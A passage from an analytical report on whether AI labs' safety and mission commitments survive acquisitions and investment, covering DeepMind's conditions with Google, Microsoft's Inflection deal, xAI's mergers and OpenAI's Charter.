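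The two studies cover different periods, and the later one has the advantage of a large matched comparison group. Neither supports the view that a profit-seeking owner always destroys a mission. But hospitals differ from most companies with a social purpose. They need licences, depend on public insurance and report a great deal of data, and state officials often review their sale. If a hospital's mission survives a sale, this outside scrutiny may be the reason, and few buyers of an ice-cream company or a messaging app face similar scrutiny.

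All this evidence is also limited because sellers rarely obtain a binding promise in the first place. Bebchuk and colleagues found this for employee protections in their study of 105 private equity purchases. The companies with elaborate protections are unusual because they involve stubborn founders, controlling families or governments, so an ordinary seller who copied their contracts might get worse results.

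### What the lasting promises had in common

The five cases look different depending on which test of survival comes first.

| Company | Legal form | First serious conflict | Wording | Practice | Independent enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Public assurance | After 2.5 years | Replaced | Ended for account data | The FTC, which brought no case |
| Ben & Jerry's | Merger covenant | After 21 years | Remains | Disputed | Mostly lost by 2026 |
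| The Times | Conditions of government consent | After about a year | Released after 41 years | Doubtful from 1982 | None since 2022 |
| Dow Jones | Agreement with a special committee | After 4 months | Remains | Weakened in 2008 | A committee with a narrow veto |
| Reuters | Special share | None comparable | Remains | Largely remains | Trustees with a founders' share |

Reuters' trustees could exercise their power by voting, so they did not have to persuade a court that someone had betrayed the company's values. A separate company owned the share that gave them this power. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's sat on the board of a subsidiary that Unilever owned outright, and a later owner could rewrite the rules on who could be a director. The directors may still win the dispute over those rules, but they have to do so in court, and most of them have already left.

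It also helped that the trustees were watching for an event that was easy to recognise, a shareholder passing 15%. By contrast, people can disagree indefinitely about whether a statement on Gaza belongs to an ice-cream company's historical mission. But owners can get around a precise power too. The newspapers' guardians had one over dismissals, and both owners' first moves avoided it.

The buyer's incentives probably mattered at least as much as the device. Readers and banks pay for Reuters' news partly because they trust it to be independent, so an owner who interfered would damage what it had bought. Unilever profited for two decades from a brand known for its principles, and the conflict became serious only when the board's decisions began to upset investors and governments. Facebook, by contrast, made its money from the kind of data that WhatsApp had promised not to share. Five cases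 are too few to separate the effect of a good device from that of an owner with little reason to interfere. A long peaceful period is weak evidence that a device works, because the promise may not yet have conflicted much with the owner's interests.

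## What became of the conditions DeepMind set when Google bought it?

DeepMind, an AI lab in London, is the closest precedent because its founders negotiated safety conditions before they sold the whole company to Google in January 2014. They wanted a board to oversee the ethics and safety of their technology and a ban on its military use. The board has had only one known meeting, and Google now supplies DeepMind's AI to the American military. The buyer's role is also much clearer than Amazon's at Goodreads, because Google refused to give DeepMind more independence and signed the military contracts itself.

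### What Google agreed to in 2014

Google paid about $600 million. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, had spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms, according to *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843. DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to pay for its research by designing games, so Hassabis could have refused to sell if Google had rejected his conditions.

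The evidence for the military condition comes mainly from Hassabis. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind in June 2026 over its military work, quotes him in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* as saying that the acquisition agreement barred "technology coming out of DeepMind" from military or intelligence use. In a TIME interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis about a contract against military use. Hassabis defended the later change of policy and did not dispute that the contract had existed.

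Perrigo describes the pledge slightly differently, as covering military or weapons purposes. That wording might allow a spy agency to sift intercepted messages with DeepMind's AI, which a ban on intelligence use would prevent.

9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* reported the plan for the board in 2014. Hodson later learned of a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drawn up. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core artificial general intelligence (AGI), whenever DeepMind might create it. The sale terms also prevented Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. Hodson's account of the agreement relies on one unnamed person familiar with the deal. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about it and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from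 the earliest days".

If the account is right, the founders got something much stronger than a published policy. But the board's main power would take effect only once DeepMind had built AGI, and people in the field still disagree about what counts as AGI. Until then, Google could presumably sell DeepMind's ordinary products without asking the board.

The text of the agreement and of the military condition isn't public, so outsiders don't know whether the two were in one document, how long they were to last, whether Google and DeepMind could jointly amend them, or who could sue to enforce them. If only Google and DeepMind could sue, the conditions had the same weakness as the promises to Ben & Jerry's, because Google owned DeepMind. The founders may have held rights of their own, but no public lawsuit over either condition is known.

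### An ethics board with one known meeting

The Ethics Board met in August 2015, about nineteen months after the sale, and no later meeting is publicly known. Elon Musk, who took part, helped found OpenAI, a rival lab, that December. His case showed that outside overseers who know enough about AI to judge a lab's most sensitive work may also be able to compete with it, so DeepMind had good reason to be careful about what it told them.

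Hassabis later said he expected to disclose the members' names shortly. The names were still secret when Hodson wrote in 2019, though a source close to both companies said that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board. So the board may have kept its legal powers for years after it stopped meeting. It could hardly have used them without meeting, and because its membership was secret, nobody outside could ask the members why they had stopped.

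In October 2017 DeepMind launched a unit to study the effects of AI on society. In its announcement, DeepMind (2017) said that AI should remain under "meaningful human control" and serve socially beneficial purposes. The unit was a research group, not the board that Google had agreed to. It could publish awkward findings about AI, but publishing them did not give it control over what Google did with the technology.

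### The attempt to regain independence

DeepMind's founders evidently found the 2014 terms inadequate, because they soon began negotiating for better ones. Much of what is public about this effort, known as Project Mario, comes from *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's (2026) biography of Hassabis. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. This access was unusual, but it also means much of the story reflects how one side remembers it.

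The founders wanted a new board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (Google's parent company) and three independent members. Neither company would have had a majority, so the independent members would have settled any dispute between the two, and whoever chose those members could have influenced the outcome. The new board would still have been a bigger concession than the Ethics Board, because it would have governed DeepMind from the start, not only after AGI arrived.

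By 2016 the two sides had a term sheet, a summary of a deal's main points that usually isn't binding until lawyers turn it into a contract. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) noted that Pichai had called AI the key to the company's future. Google therefore had an obvious reason to keep its best AI lab.

DeepMind's founders then planned to turn the lab into a "global interest company". The name resembles that of the community interest company, a British legal form for businesses that serve a social purpose. No law provides for a global version, so the founders would have had to write its protections into the company's constitution and its contracts with Alphabet. Fudzilla compares the planned structure to those that nonprofit groups use, and reports that the founders worried about a single corporation controlling such powerful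 technology.

LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion to support the plan. By 2018 the terms under discussion included $15 billion over ten years. That deal collapsed as well, and in 2021 Hassabis told staff the talks were over.

A board made up mainly of Google executives would now review DeepMind's work. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a report in The Verge, names Google's Advanced Technology Review Council but does not mention what had happened to the Ethics Board. Google's executives work for the buyer, so they cannot serve as an independent check on it, even if they are sincere about safety.

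### Why DeepMind's leverage failed

DeepMind did have some leverage over Google. Hodson reports that many employees felt more loyalty to Hassabis and his mission than to the parent company. If he had left, some would probably have followed, and Google did not want them to end up at Facebook or Apple. DeepMind also brought Google excellent publicity. When its program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, 280 million people watched. Larry Page, the Google co-founder then running Alphabet, was also sympathetic.

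Money was the obvious weakness. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, even after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. At that year's exchange rate, the loss was about $360 million, so Hoffman's $1 billion would have covered less than three years of such losses. An independent DeepMind might also have lost the income from Alphabet. The $15 billion under discussion in 2018, an average of $1.5 billion a year, was more realistic, but few organisations other than Alphabet could have provided it, so DeepMind was in effect asking its owner to keep paying while giving up control.

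DeepMind also needed a lot of computing power, which only a few large companies could supply. Perrigo thinks this gave Google more leverage over Hassabis than Hassabis might like to admit. A threat to leave is not very convincing if the lab cannot do its work anywhere else. The 2014 terms may have stopped Google from simply taking DeepMind's technology, but nothing public suggests that the founders could have taken it with them.

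The founders also had a personal reason to stay. They were nearing the date when they could leave with the full proceeds of the sale, and Hassabis's stock was probably worth around £100 million. A source close to the company told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed that date back by two years. Hodson doubts that money would have decided the matter for Hassabis, who cares about it mainly as a means of doing his research. But staff were free to leave one at a time, and it is hard to keep even a loyal team together through years of negotiation.

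Finally, the executives who supported DeepMind could be replaced. Page stepped down in December 2019, and Pichai, who had objected to the earlier plan, took over Alphabet as well as Google. Staff loyalty, good publicity and a friendly boss had probably made Google more patient with DeepMind, but none of them obliged Pichai to sign anything. By 2016 Google already owned DeepMind, so Hassabis could no longer bargain by refusing to sell.

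### Patient data at DeepMind Health

DeepMind's separate promises about medical records fared differently. In February 2016 it set up a division, DeepMind Health, under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder who later started the lab Inflection. The division built Streams, an app to warn doctors when patients were getting worse. The app needed sensitive data from hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), and by the end of 2017 Suleyman had agreements with four large hospitals. By then the information commissioner, who regulates data protection, had found that one partner hospital had broken the law in handling patient data.

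Suleyman wrote in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". He also set up an Independent Review Panel of well-known people from British health care and technology. In November 2018 Google created its own health division, and five days later it emerged that DeepMind Health would join Google's effort. Hodson reports that DeepMind gave its partner hospitals only three days' notice.

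Hodson writes that Suleyman's promise "seemed to have been broken". DeepMind replied that none of its contracts had yet moved to Google and that they would move only with the hospitals' consent. It also said that even if Streams became a Google service, Google would not be able to use the patient data for its other products as a result.

DeepMind's reply is partly persuasive, because Suleyman's sentence can mean either that Google would never handle the data or that Google would never combine it with data from people's searches and email. Moving Streams to Google broke the promise in the first sense but not in the second. Many patients would naturally have understood it in the first sense, since a Google app for doctors is a Google service.

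The contracts protected the data better than Suleyman's assurance did. The hospitals that had signed them were outside Google's control and, by DeepMind's account, could refuse to let the contracts move to Google. But a hospital that had come to rely on Streams might find it hard to refuse, and patients had no say.

The panel closed when Google absorbed the unit. Its members had already disagreed about how much power it had. Mike Bracken left in December 2017 because he feared it was more for show than for oversight, according to several people familiar with his departure. They told Hodson that Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director, a board member who does not manage the company. DeepMind said it did not recall this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, thought it offered "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, because members could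 speak freely about what they found.

Huppert was right that openness can be valuable, since a panel that can publish criticism may embarrass a company into changing course. The Ethics Board had stronger powers on paper, but the public never learned what it did. The panel, however, could not stop Google from absorbing the unit it reviewed, and a company can close an advisory panel more easily than it can remove directors who have legal powers.

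### From a military ban to "any lawful government purpose"

The military condition of 2014 applied to DeepMind's technology. In June 2018 Google adopted a narrower rule for the whole company, in response to protests by thousands of employees over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The rule was part of a set of AI Principles, which included a list of uses Google would not pursue. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that Google would refuse work likely to cause overall harm, including many kinds of weapons and surveillance.

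The principles allowed other military work. Pichai said Google would continue to work with governments and the military in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue, according to Prothom Alo's *Google won't deploy AI to build military weapons*. If the 2014 condition barred all military use, as Hassabis has described it, DeepMind's technology remained under a stricter rule than the rest of Google's. DeepMind and its founders also signed a public pledge in 2018 not to help anyone develop or use lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

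| Date | Promise or change | What it covered | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Condition of the sale | DeepMind's technology | Military or intelligence use, by Hassabis's description |
| 2018 | Google's AI Principles | All of Google | Weapons meant to injure people; surveillance that violates international norms |
| 2018 | Public pledge | DeepMind and the people who signed | Support for lethal autonomous weapons |
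| 2025 | Revised AI Principles | All of Google | No weapons or surveillance use by name |
| 2026 | Pentagon contract | Google's AI for classified work | No lawful use, in binding terms |

The AI Principles affected Google's decisions for a time. Turner's longer essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), credits them with leading Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018. But Google had written the principles by itself and could change them without anyone else's agreement.

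In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its research groups, to try to catch up with its competitors (Alba and Love, 2023, *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams*). The merger made the old condition harder to interpret. The combined unit, Google DeepMind, builds the Gemini models, all of which are arguably technology "coming out of DeepMind". Google could answer that the condition concerned a company whose work is no longer separate. An independent enforcer might have insisted on settling this before the merger.

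By 2024 Google was selling cloud services, including DeepMind's AI, to the American and Israeli militaries. About 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of its staff, signed a letter that year asking the company to end its military contracts. TechSpot, citing TIME, reported that executives had not addressed their concerns.

On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing revised principles, without the previous bans on weapons and surveillance. When Perrigo asked him that April whether he had compromised, he said no. He argued that the world had become more dangerous and that Google needed to work with governments to defend democratic values. He also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental rule had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

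Turner objects that Google cannot remove the prohibitions and honestly claim that nothing has changed. Hassabis has a partial defence, since Google may well have weighed benefits against harms all along. But employees and customers knew the result in advance when the prohibitions were in place. Now people outside the company have to trust whoever does the weighing, and they seldom learn what was decided.

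#### The Pentagon contract of 2026

In January 2026, the Pentagon gave AI companies 180 days to accept contracts allowing any lawful use of their models. Google signed a classified agreement in late April. According to press reports quoted in Turner's longer essay, the agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose" and requires Google to help adjust the AI's safety settings and filters at the government's request.

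The contract addresses the old concerns by stating that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Turner concludes that the "should not" language binds nobody. The full contract is not public, so he may be missing a clause that helps, though any oversight clause would have to work without a veto. Google would also struggle to spot misuse on a classified network it cannot see into.

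Google told staff that selling access to its commercial models on standard industry terms was a responsible way to support national security. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight firms with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). OpenAI, which nobody had bought, had already made its own deal, so an independent DeepMind might have made one too. But it would have made that decision itself, without a large cloud business with government customers to protect.

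More than 600 employees had asked Pichai to refuse classified AI contracts. In a separate petition, more than 250 people at Google DeepMind asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to take up the cause. Google signed anyway, and Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 pm. Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director also resigned over the contracts in June and accused management of losing its "moral compass".

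The protests continued in October, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned over the military contracts, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). The BBC spoke to several others who had resigned recently or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). They are few compared with the thousands who work at the company, and when they resign, it loses the people who most wanted it to keep its promise.

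Some staff chose to unionise instead. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot on recognition. About 1,000 people would qualify for membership, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The company said it had listened to employees on both sides and acted in good faith. Unlike a petition, the result of a ballot would bind Google. But a union's legal powers mostly concern pay and working conditions, so recognition might give staff a better way to object to military work without giving them a veto over it.

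### Hassabis's case against charters

Hassabis no longer thinks the kind of protection he sought in 2014 works. He told Mallaby that he had first wanted safety arrangements that did not depend on trusting Google. He came to believe that a board of overseers would probably make the wrong decision "when it came to the crunch". He was equally doubtful about a safety charter, because people who write firm rules years in advance will probably "draw the lines in the wrong places". He decided it was better to earn Google's trust and take part in the discussion when a safety question came up.

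DeepMind's history partly supports this argument. Under the Review Agreement, the Ethics Board would take control when AGI arrived, but Google had to make important decisions about DeepMind's technology long before anyone agreed that it had. The military condition may also have been too broad. Read literally, it would have barred DeepMind from helping an army defend its hospitals against hackers. Hassabis now regards work on cyber defence and biosecurity as a moral duty, and many people who oppose autonomous weapons would agree.

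If the original prohibitions were badly drawn, they could have been amended. The founders could have asked for a rule that an independent body had the power to change, so that DeepMind could take on cyber defence without dropping its objection to weapons. Google's 2025 revision went much further than correcting an error. It removed the named prohibitions altogether, and Google itself decided how much more freedom it should have.

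Hassabis's criticism of boards is harder to test against this record, because DeepMind never had a working one. The Ethics Board met once that we know of, and Alphabet never agreed to the board with three independent members. Hassabis may be right that such a board would have failed in a crisis. But an insider with a say in the company's decisions would face the same crisis, usually with a salary, shares and old colleagues to think about.

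Turner's main evidence against the seat is the Pentagon contract. Hassabis was chief executive when Google signed it, and Turner found no binding concession to the staff who objected. Turner had written 25 pages of alternative contract terms, with a review body to oversee them, and sent them to Hassabis on 1 April. By his account, Hassabis told him to have two senior policy people evaluate the proposal, and they never gave him a verdict.

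Turner is a participant in the dispute and could not see most of what happened above him. He admits that Hassabis may have averted something worse. In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg saw refer to an internal ethics review. So people inside Google could sometimes stop a weapons project, at least when its purpose was obvious. A contract for any lawful use makes that harder, because Google agrees before anyone proposes a particular use.

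Outsiders cannot tell whether private influence is working. If Hassabis had argued hard against the contract and lost, the public record would look much the same as if he had supported it. A veto would at least have left a record of whether its holder used it.

Influence that depends on a founder's position can also weaken when that position changes. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported on 5 August that Hassabis was handing over day-to-day control to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, reports to Pichai. Hassabis said the move would give him time to focus on the big picture and influence what comes next. An engineer told Fortune (2026) that reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for a while, though Google denied that power was shifting from London to its headquarters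 in California. Hassabis may still influence Pichai, but he no longer runs the lab whose technology he once tried to protect, and the trust he built with Google's leaders does not pass automatically to his successor.

Hassabis still supports outside rules. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* reports that in July 2026 he proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body within the US government, and compares it to FINRA, the organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body could revise its rules as the technology changed, which would meet his objection to limits set years in advance. It could also apply those rules to Google no matter who was running DeepMind.

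## What happens when a buyer takes a lab's staff and technology, or merges it with a sister company?

Google bought all of DeepMind to get its staff and technology, and had to accept conditions first. A licence-and-hire deal can give a buyer much the same things without any conditions. A charter binds only the company that adopted it, and the staff, the computing contracts and a copy of the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run) can all move to another company.

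Suppose Alder, the invented lab, has given an outside panel a special share with a veto over its releases. A larger firm hires Alder's engineers, pays Alder for a non-exclusive licence to its technology, and copies the model's weights. The panel can't stop the larger firm from releasing the model, because the veto covers only Alder's own releases. Delaware requires a shareholder vote before a company sells nearly all its assets, but that rule probably doesn't apply here because Alder still owns its technology.

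Alder could have protected itself better by requiring the panel's consent to any licence of its weights. The engineers could still have left, but their new employer would have risked a lawsuit if they used what they had built at Alder. Microsoft told the UK's competition regulator that it had licensed Inflection's technology to remove the same kind of risk.

### Inflection and Microsoft

Inflection had made more safety promises than most start-ups. In *An Inflection point*, its founders, Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023), said they had made it a public benefit corporation because AI needed a "safety-first approach". They called that status only "a modest step in the right direction". The company's stated purpose was to use AI to improve "human well-being and productivity" while working for the common good.

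In July 2023 Inflection joined the White House commitments. Inflection AI's *The precautionary principle* (2023) described safety as the reason for founding the company. That October, Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) barred the launch of any model that failed the company's internal evaluations, and let a safety team independent of the product teams delay a launch or scrap a feature. But the team worked for Inflection, and the policy gave nobody outside the company a way to enforce it.

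On 19 March 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that Suleyman would run a new division, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. Most of their colleagues went with them. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes the other parts of the deal. Microsoft licensed Inflection's intellectual property, increased its line of credit, and agreed to lend back some of the departing engineers for a transition period. Inflection and its shareholders waived any claims against Microsoft over the hiring. Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters, but the CMA left the details out of its published decision.

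Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence and about $30 million for the waiver, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*. Inflection was using the licence fee to pay some investors 1.5 times what they had put in, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*. The shareholders who might have defended Inflection's purpose in court had agreed not to sue Microsoft over the hiring, and some were making a good profit. They may still have been able to sue Inflection's own directors, but they had little reason to.

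Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for the rest of Inflection. It already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want Pi, Inflection's chatbot, or Pi's users and trademark. These all stayed with Inflection, along with the charter.

Inflection might not have done much with its charter even if it had stayed independent. The CMA found that Pi had failed to build up its user base and would have struggled to win customers from its rivals. The staff who left for Microsoft still worked under some safety promises, because Microsoft had also signed the White House commitments. But Inflection's own rule about failed evaluations did not bind Microsoft.

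#### The company left behind

Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024) named Sean White as chief executive and announced a shift towards business customers. It also promised to keep Pi running for now, leave its privacy policies unchanged and share no user data without explicit consent. A year later, White said in Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) that Microsoft had received a copy of the code but no user information. If he is right, Inflection kept its privacy promise better than WhatsApp did.

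Inflection now needed less computing power. It tried to pass on some of its capacity and sought a partial refund from its cloud supplier, CoreWeave, according to people quoted by the Daily Maverick. In August 2024 it limited how many messages free users could send to Pi. White also took the company out of the race to build AGI, which he called a distraction.

Yet in May 2024, two months after the deal, Inflection signed new safety commitments at the summit in Seoul. Signatories agreed to set limits on the risks they would tolerate, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. They were to publish the details before a summit in France in early 2025, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Inflection's 2023 policy had set no such limits. In late 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*,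 a list kept by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, still included Inflection among the signatories that had not published a framework.

Inflection signed the commitments after changing course, and White told Tech Brew in 2025 that the company was one of seven leading the development of frontier models. Both points weaken the argument Inflection could make that it no longer builds the kind of model the commitments were meant for.

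Inflection AI passes the first test of survival, at least for its stated purpose. It still describes itself as a PBC with a mission to improve human well-being, and it still runs Pi. There is too little evidence to tell whether the safety team survived the departures or ever blocked a launch. Shareholders can presumably still enforce the purpose clause against Inflection, but they cannot use it to control what its former staff build at Microsoft.

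### Why competition authorities called it a merger

In September 2024 the CMA concluded that the deal counted as a merger, even though Microsoft had bought no shares. The test in British merger law is whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct, and the law defines an enterprise by its activities instead of its legal identity. Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets", much as if it had hired people and bought equipment on the open market. It said that employees had made their own decisions and that no job offer depended on anyone else accepting.

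The CMA disagreed, because Microsoft had gained an established team that could continue its earlier work immediately. It considered the team and its know-how enough to count as an enterprise, even without the licence. The deal also met a market-share test, because Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25% of UK visits to chatbots, although Inflection contributed at most five percentage points and the CMA counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's. The CMA still cleared the deal, because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was too small and too easy to copy for its loss to harm competition much.

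The European Commission also considered the deal a merger in substance, but dropped the matter in September 2024 after member states withdrew their requests for a review. Two months later, Germany's competition authority decided that such a deal could fall under merger control, but that it could not intervene because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

These decisions make it harder for a buyer to avoid merger review by taking a company's staff and technology without buying its shares, but they do little to protect a safety charter. The CMA found that part of Inflection's business had moved to Microsoft. Microsoft did not take on Inflection's stated purpose, and the CMA had no reason to ask about that because its job was to protect competition. A government can attach other conditions to a sale, as Britain did with The Times, but only if the law lets it consider more than competition.

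### Character.AI, Adept and Scale AI

Two similar deals soon followed. In June 2024 Amazon hired the chief executive and part of the team of Adept, a start-up building AI agents, and licensed its technology. In August Google rehired the two founders of Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters. Google also hired some of the start-up's researchers and licensed its models non-exclusively. Neither start-up is on METR's list of companies that signed the Seoul commitments, and neither was known for promises as specific as Inflection's.

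Character.AI kept most of its staff and its chatbot service. Families later sued it and Google over harm to children, including suicides. White cited Character.AI's "really bad incidents" as an example of what a PBC should avoid. At least one of the deaths came before the deal, so the founders' departure cannot explain that death. In late 2025, after the founders had left, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Lawsuits and bad publicity are a likelier reason for this stricter policy than any charter.

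Before its deal with Amazon, Adept had hoped to build both general intelligence and a product for businesses. It said that continuing with both would have required a lot of attention to fundraising, and it kept only the business product after the deal. Like Inflection, Adept had money problems before its deal. Too little is public about Adept's safety work to judge whether its practice changed.

Meta made a much larger deal in June 2025, when it paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale prepares training data and tests models for other labs, and had joined the White House commitments in 2023. Meta's stake carried no votes, so Scale kept its own board and, formally, its commitments. It is unclear whether Scale's safety practice changed, but the deal made it less independent as a tester and a less convincing judge of Meta's rivals, because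 Meta now owned almost half of it.

### xAI's mergers with X and SpaceX

Elon Musk controlled xAI, the lab that makes the Grok chatbot, and the two companies it later merged with, the social network X and the rocket company SpaceX. No independent seller could therefore demand conditions the way DeepMind's founders had. Minority shareholders could care about the price, but Musk did not need to bargain with anyone over safety.

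xAI gave up its main legal commitment ten months before its first merger, with X. Musk had founded the company in 2023 as Nevada's version of a PBC, to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that Nevada law required a yearly public report on the company's impact and an assessment by an outsider. xAI dropped the status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

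Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group that found the filings, accused xAI of using its public benefit corporation (PBC) status for publicity, according to a Dailymotion summary of CNBC's reporting. According to the same summary, xAI never published an impact report, and Musk's lawyer was still calling it a PBC in court filings in May 2025, a year after it dropped the status. The accusation is a guess at Musk's motives, so the lack of impact reports is better evidence that the status had little practical effect. Musk, xAI's founder, gave up the status without any buyer asking him to.

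xAI signed the Seoul commitments in the same month that it dropped PBC status. It had replaced a legal duty with a voluntary promise, though the new promise was more specific about dangerous models.

| Date | Event | Legal commitment | Published safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Musk founds xAI | PBC status in Nevada | None |
| May 2024 | xAI drops PBC status | None from its corporate form | Promised at Seoul |
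| March 2025 | Merger with X | None from its corporate form | Draft, published in February |
| February 2026 | Merger into SpaceX | California's SB 53, in force since January | Full framework, published in August 2025 |
| June 2026 | SpaceX lists its shares | SB 53 | Required by SB 53 |

xAI's safety policy survived its merger with X and became more definite under the combined company. METR (2025) counted xAI among twelve companies that had published such a policy by March of that year. xAI's was a draft, which the company said it would revise within three months. The fuller version, called the Risk Management Framework, took about six months and came out in August, after the merger.

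#### What a former engineer alleges

The policy's effect on xAI's practice is much less certain. Devin Kim, an engineer who left in September 2025, has sued xAI and SpaceX, claiming that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that he now runs an AI safety think tank. The fullest account of his complaint is in 凤凰网's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese news site's report of a TechCrunch story. Kim alleges that he repeatedly criticised xAI for failing to prioritise safety. He worried that Grok might encourage discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. He argues that Grok's later hateful posts and comparison of itself to Hitler proved him right.

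Neither company had commented when the story appeared, a few days before SpaceX's public listing. Kim's claims are untested, and a former employee suing for wrongful dismissal has an obvious interest in them. But Grok's public posts about Hitler in July 2025 are hard to reconcile with careful testing. They came after the merger with X and before the one with SpaceX. Musk ran xAI throughout, so the timing is weak evidence of whether the merger mattered.

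At the AI Seoul Summit (2024), xAI and the other signatories also promised to assign "sufficient resources" to their safety commitments. xAI does not publish the size of its safety staff, so outsiders cannot compare it before and after each merger. Kim's departure is a single case, and the two sides may not agree on why he left.

#### SpaceX and its public shareholders

The second merger made xAI part of SpaceX, whose main business was rockets and satellites. xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). It kept releasing models, including Grok 4.7 that September, which came with safety upgrades (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). These upgrades are welcome, but they don't show whether anyone at SpaceX could stop a release that Musk wanted.

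California's SB 53 now gives the state more power over xAI than xAI's status as a public benefit corporation gave anyone outside the company. The mergers also make xAI less likely to fall below the law's revenue threshold, because the revenue of X and SpaceX now counts. But SpaceX can still rewrite xAI's safety policy.

SpaceX's public listing in June brought in new shareholders but left Musk with about 84% of the votes, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry. The new shareholders can sue if SpaceX misleads them about a serious risk, but they cannot elect a board that would be stricter about safety. Parekh also describes talks on merging SpaceX with Tesla, Musk's car company. If Musk's extra votes carried over, he would hold about 74% of the combined company's votes, enough to choose its directors by himself.

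## Has OpenAI's nonprofit control survived outside investment?

Nobody has bought OpenAI, which Musk also co-founded, or merged it with another company. It has instead raised well over $100 billion from outside investors, and has twice changed its legal structure to make that easier. The charity that founded it, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can still stop a hostile takeover, but has much less say in the company's ordinary business than it used to. Nobody knows how firmly the charity's directors would resist a sale or a risky launch that the company's managers wanted.

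### What OpenAI promised in its Charter

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. Its purpose, according to its certificate of incorporation as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, rather than to serve "the private gain of any person".

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", using the legal term for the duty directors owe to those they serve. It expected to need a lot of money, and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could get in the way of benefiting everyone.

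In the Charter, OpenAI also promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left too little time for safety. It said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

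OpenAI could lose most of its business by keeping this promise, and OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. The Charter was a published policy that gave no rival or member of the public a right to enforce the promise. The nonprofit's directors did, however, have a legal duty to its charitable purpose, which the attorneys general of Delaware and California could enforce.

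### Investors and the dismissal of Altman

By 2019 OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit arm. The nonprofit controlled the new company's management, and OpenAI capped investors' profits. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

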